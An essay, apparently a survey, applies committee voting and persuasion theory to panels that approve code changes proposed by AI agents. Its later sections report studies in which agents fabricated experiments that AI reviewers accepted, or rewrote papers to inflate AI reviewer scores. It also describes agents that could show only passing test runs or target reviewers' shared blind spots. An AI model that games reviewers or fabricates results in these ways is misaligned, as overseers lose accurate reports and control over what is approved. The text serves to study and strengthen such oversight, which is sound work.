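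The proposer gains because member 1 cannot take back her vote. If she could, she would withdraw it whenever the second test went against her, and the proposer would win only 59.5% of the time with the same two tests. A committee could therefore remove this advantage by letting members change their votes until all the evidence is in. The proposer also benefits from being able to stop as soon as he has two votes, since more evidence could not help him after that.

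A single member who updates correctly reaches the same belief whether the evidence arrives at once or in stages. But according to *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), a proposer can gain from presenting evidence in stages if the member's updating is biased, for instance if each new result moves her only part of the way to the correct belief.

Khantadze and colleagues compare ways of using public evidence. Bardhi and Guo leave open how a proposer should combine private messages with voting in turn when approval does not have to be unanimous.

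### When later members copy earlier ones

Members may stop using their own information once they see how others have voted, which economists call herding. In the usual models, each person's choice affects only herself, so she has no reason to think about what others will do later. Ali and Kartik (2012), in *Herding with collective preferences*, show that herding can also be an equilibrium in a committee, however many votes the committee requires.

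Suppose nine members decide by majority, good and bad projects are equally common, and each member has a threshold of 1 and a signal that is correct 70% of the time. If the first two members vote yes, the third infers that both had favourable signals. Even if her own signal is unfavourable, there is still one more favourable signal than unfavourable, so she is 70% sure that the project is good and votes yes. Later members can't infer her signal from her vote, so they are in the same position as she was and also vote yes. The committee herds as soon as either side leads by two votes.

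Ali and Kartik show that a strategic member never gains by voting against her signal to prevent a herd. Suppose the first member votes yes and the second also has a favourable signal. If the second votes yes, her colleagues will stop using their signals, so she might vote no to keep their votes informative. But if her false no led to a herd against the project, that herd would begin when no votes led by two. Counting her vote as a yes, to match her signal, would make the evidence level, so she would have no reason to prefer rejection. Once a herd has begun, a member who expects everyone else to copy loses nothing by copying too.

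The same committee has an equilibrium in which each member ignores earlier votes and follows her own signal. The third member's vote then matters only if the other eight split evenly, so she learns nothing useful from an early lead of two. The committee makes the wrong decision 9.9% of the time in this equilibrium and 16.0% of the time when it herds. In a very large committee, the error rate would be close to zero without herding but about 15.5% with it.

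Dekel and Piccione doubt that herding explains much of what happens in real elections, because strategic voters know that the outcome depends on everyone. Ali and Kartik reply that herding suits less sophisticated voters, since it requires no pivotal reasoning. Their proof assumes that all members have the same threshold and equally accurate signals, and they do not claim that a committee will choose the herding equilibrium over others.

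Under unanimity, any outcome that herding produces when members vote in turn can also arise when they vote simultaneously. A single no vote defeats the proposal, so members only need to plan how to vote if everyone before them has voted yes. The first two members follow their signals and the rest vote yes whatever their signals, which is also an equilibrium when all vote at once.

### Members who find pivotal reasoning hard

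Esponda and Vespa's participants voted correctly far more often when they saw the computers' votes than when they had to imagine them. Voting in turn gives later members the same help, but the first member still has to imagine all her colleagues' votes.

Voting in turn protects sincere members when the approval rule is weaker than unanimity, because the proposer can no longer spread bad projects over different coalitions without their noticing. Under unanimity, it can hurt them. When sincere members with thresholds 4, 2 and 1 vote at once on independent studies, the project passes 30.7% of the time. If they vote in turn with the strictest first, the proposer gives her a study that passes 3/28 of bad projects. Her approval leaves her colleagues 80% sure that the project is good, so they approve it without evidence of their own, much as members do in the persuasion cascades of *Consensus building*.

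If the most lenient member votes first, the persuader can use studies that pass 3/7, 1/2 and 1/2 of bad projects. Each favourable result, combined with the approvals already cast, is just enough to persuade the next member, and 3/28 of bad projects again get past all three. The project passes 37.5% of the time in either order, and the strictest member's expected payoff falls from 0.27 to zero.

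## Panels that sign off on proposals from AI systems

The proposer can also be an AI system. Suppose a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software by itself, proposes a change to a company's payment service. Three reviewers, who may be people or other models, must sign off on it. One is responsible for security, one for correct payments and one for running costs. The theory's terms translate as follows, and they would apply in the same way to a proposed experiment or research plan.

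| In the theory | In the review of a code change |
|---|---|
| Threshold of doubt | The harm a reviewer sees in a bad change, relative to the benefit of a good one. If she puts it at 19, she must be 95% sure before approving |
| General evidence | A summary by the agent that may reflect anything about the change |
| Individual evidence | A security scan for the security reviewer, a cost measurement for the cost reviewer |
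| Public evidence | One review page that everyone reads |
| Private messages | Separate chats in which the agent answers each reviewer's questions |
| Approval rule | The number of approvals the company requires before it adopts the change |

### How well the assumptions fit

The theory assumes a proposer who wants approval regardless of the project's merits. Whether an AI system behaves this way depends on its training. If developers reward an agent whenever reviewers accept its work, bad work that passes review gets the same reward as good work.

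In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) deliberately rewarded a model for persuasion. The model argues for a claim taken from human debates, and a second model reports its opinion on a seven-step scale. The first model's score depends only on how far that opinion moves towards the claim. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 moved it further. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns reward, made a model with 3 billion parameters comparable to large ones, and the gains carried over to other listeners.

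The experiment shows that training can produce a persuader indifferent to merit, but not that the ordinary training of coding agents does so. The listener in the evaluations was always the same small model, although 45 people who checked 149 of the conversations found its changes of opinion broadly reasonable. An agent whose objective also includes quality may still fit the theory, since Alonso and Câmara's results on approval rules hold for such a proposer if it ranks the possible outcomes as the members do.

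The commitment assumption fits less well. In Cheng and You's training set-up, the persuader learns the true state before it writes. A coding agent is in the same position if it runs its tests before writing a summary, and that summary is cheap talk unless reviewers can check it. The process comes much closer to commitment if the company chooses the tests in advance and the results go straight into a log.

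An agent can easily rerun a test many times and show only the passes, but Arieli and Stewart's result suggests that this matters little if reviewers take it into account. Fabricated results are a bigger problem. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run. AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers, and some reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. The paper also cites an audit of AI-produced research by Luo and colleagues. Auditors who saw only the manuscript detected hidden faults with 53.7% accuracy, compared with 81.5% when they also had records of the work.

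### Reviewers who do not correct for presentation

The theory also assumes that reviewers know how the proposer produced the evidence and take this into account. AI reviewers of scientific papers do not seem to do this.

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had an agent revise more than 500 unpublished papers on machine learning and related fields. The agent rewrote the framing, the discussion of earlier work and other parts of the presentation, but left the data, figures, equations and results alone. It then read the AI reviewer's comments and revised again, for up to eight rounds, keeping a new version only if the reviews improved. Across three reviewer models, the average score rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Drawing attention to a paper's strengths worked reliably, but trying to explain away its weaknesses often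 backfired.

Much smaller edits can also work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. Their main results cover 80 papers that conferences had rejected. Using the best of three rewording strategies, they raised the ratings of about 38% of the papers by a statistically significant amount. The average rise among these was 1.31 points with one reviewer model and 0.88 with another. One of the strategies exaggerated the paper's claims, so not every edit was neutral. Each attack cost about a dollar, and wording tuned against one model also worked on others.

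These results conflict with Bayes plausibility, the rule that evidence cannot change a reviewer's average belief. A reviewer that knew an agent had tried many wordings and kept the most flattering would lower the paper's score to correct for this, so scores should not rise on average. The usual ceiling on a proposer's success, p(1 + 1/ℓ), depends on this correction. If reviewers don't make it, an agent can exceed the ceiling without any new evidence.

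### How well models judge proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. The test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Models had to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

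The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would be right 77% of the time, but this estimate applies only to pairs with a clear favourite. Before any discussion or selection for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, so many proposals have no settled human judgement for a model to match.

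Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the proposals' merit. Swapping the order of two proposals changed one model's stated probability by an average of 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question.

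A model can also match typical human scores without being a good judge. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1's scores for research proposals were closer to the human panel's than an individual human reviewer's were, with an average error of 0.48 against 0.57. Yet AI judges did not consistently separate stronger from weaker proposals.

### Committees of language models

The most direct test of approval rules comes from Sun, Xiong and colleagues in *SoK* (October 2026). Eight models that ran on local computers each judged answers to 120 user requests. People had already rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4, with 24 answers at each rating. An answer rated 3 or 4 counted as good, which made 48 good and 72 bad. The researchers then combined the models' votes into committees:

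| Committee | Bad answers approved, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B alone | 19 |
| Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, both must approve | 17 |
| The same two and Ministral 3 3B, all must approve | 13 |
| The same three, two must approve | 34 |

Adding Gemma as a second reviewer contributed almost nothing. Gemma never voted against a bad answer that Qwen had approved, and the number of bad answers approved fell from 19 to 17 only because Gemma twice failed to return a usable verdict. Under unanimity, adding Ministral stopped four more bad answers, but the committee also rejected more good ones and left more cases undecided. Under majority rule, adding Ministral doubled the number of bad answers approved to 34. Qwen had approved only 19 bad answers, so Gemma and Ministral passed at least 15 of the 34 without Qwen's approval.

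Adding members to a majority-rule committee did not help either. Among all possible committees of one, three, five or seven models, the median number of bad answers approved stayed at 44 or 45. Five of the eight models approved more than half of the bad answers on their own, and a majority vote among poor judges is no better than their individual votes. Seven-member committees varied less, approving between 42 and 50 bad answers, compared with 19 to 67 for single models. A company that could identify the best model would do better to use it alone than to let other models outvote it.

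Each model judged the answers alone, and the researchers counted the votes afterwards. The models therefore voted sincerely, in the theory's sense, and the test cannot show whether they would reason about being pivotal, which many people fail to do. No proposer adapted its evidence to the voting rule either. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) has models vote under both majority and unanimity, but the plans they vote on have listed payoffs, so the models have no evidence to interpret.

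### Why similar reviewers add little

Gemma's failure to catch Qwen's mistakes is an example of correlated errors. If reviewers tend to be wrong about the same proposals, a second approval says little that the first did not. For n reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent reviewers whose average verdict would be equally reliable:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

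However many reviewers one adds, this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculates that this rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

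Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem, and in each of the three most correlated pairs, the models came from different companies. Human panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges across three such datasets, though the comparison favours the human panels because human majorities defined the correct answers.

Other tasks give similar results:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice would give 33%.
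- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among people.
- In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges that labelled products were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than each of its members, though Kohli's did no better than its best member. Many of the models in these studies are now old, but newer ones may not be more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even when different companies built them.

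They also found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A panel's reviewers should therefore differ from the proposing agent as well as from one another.

### Two reviewers with independent and shared errors

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 code changes, of which 300 are good and 700 bad. Each reviewer approves every good change and mistakenly approves 20% of the bad ones. If e is this error rate and ρ the correlation between two reviewers' errors on bad changes, both approve a bad change with probability

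e² + ρe(1 − e).

If the two reviewers' errors are independent, both wrongly approve 4% of the bad changes, so 28 pass. If the errors have a correlation of 0.39, the figure from Kohli's panel, 10.2% pass, or about 72 changes. If the errors are identical, 20% pass, or 140 changes, and the second reviewer catches none that the first missed.

The difference matters to a reviewer who relies on her colleague. Suppose her threshold of doubt is 9, so she must be 90% sure to sign off. Her own favourable verdict makes her 68% sure. If she believes her colleague's errors are independent of hers, his approval raises this to 91%, and she signs off. If the correlation between their errors is really 0.39, she should be only 81% sure and refuse.

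More reviewers help little if the correlation comes from a shared source. Sun and colleagues describe a committee in which, with probability ρ, all members make the same judgement, and otherwise they err independently. If all must approve, the share of bad changes that pass is:

| Reviewers | Independent errors | Correlation 0.39, shared source | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
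| 2 | 4% | 10.2% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.3% | 20% |
| 9 | Almost none | 7.8% | 20% |

The third column cannot fall below ρe, or 7.8%. An agent that learns which bad changes fall into the shared blind spot could do much better than these averages, because a change that deceives one reviewer there deceives all of them. Li and colleagues found that flattering wording carries over from one model to another, which suggests that such blind spots exist.

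### What a panel can do

Some of the theory's results suggest advice for a panel, but each applies only under its own conditions. No one appears to have tested how human panels with a shared record of evidence, separate remits or a veto respond to a proposer who designs the evidence. Bouton and colleagues tested a veto in the laboratory, but without a proposer.

A single record that every reviewer reads is most useful when a proposal can pass without every vote. It rules out the private briefings that, in Bardhi and Guo's model, can win near-certain approval from strategic members. When approval must be unanimous, a shared record doesn't restrain the agent any further, and it can hurt sincere reviewers. Luo and colleagues' audit is a reason to include logs of the agent's work in the record along with the agent's summary.

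In Bardhi and Guo's theory, giving each reviewer a separate remit and a test that covers only her own concern benefits every member under rules short of unanimity, but lenient reviewers may lose from it under unanimity. This result assumes that the tests are independent and that the reviewers' concerns tend to move together. Adding encryption to the payment service, for example, might improve security but raise running costs, and the theory does not cover a panel where such conflicts are typical. The company also has to enforce the remits, because an agent that may add its own explanation to a security scan is again providing general evidence. Giving three copies of one model different remits might not make their errors independent. In *SynthAVE*, a new prompt added much less than a new model family, though all the judges there had the same task.

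Giving the strictest reviewer a veto protects the whole panel if the members agree about which changes are good and she interprets the evidence correctly. Reviewers with unrelated concerns need their own vetoes.

An AI reviewer that rejects more answers does not necessarily judge them better. In Sun and colleagues' test, the model Qwen3.6 Plus approved only 16 of the 72 bad answers, but it also approved only 23 of the 48 good ones. Anyone with a threshold of doubt above about 1.4 would have done better to reject all 120 than to follow it. A panel also needs a rule for missing votes, because under unanimity each one holds up a decision. Another model, GLM-5.3, gave no usable verdict on 39 of the 120 answers, mostly because it reached its length limit before giving one.

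Discussion before the vote helps if reviewers would agree once they had pooled their information, and if they expect one another to be honest. There is some evidence on discussion from people judging AI-written proposals, although no proposer was trying to persuade them. Baig and colleagues had researchers score proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. When researchers said they were strongly confident in a judgement, agreement with colleagues outside the pair was 59% before discussion and 68% after it. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the discussion itself seems to have raised agreement. Across all judgements, however, agreement fell from 53% to 49%.

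The recorded conversations suggest why the benefit was uneven. Of 129 disagreements, 17% arose because somebody had misread the proposal and 9% because somebody did not know of earlier work. A colleague can easily correct both problems. Talking is less likely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about what would work, or the 21% that came from different views of what matters in a proposal.

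Discussion among similar models could reinforce their shared mistakes. When Kohli had each model reason step by step before answering, the correlation between the models' errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46. The models did not see one another's reasoning, so the effect of actual discussion is still untested.
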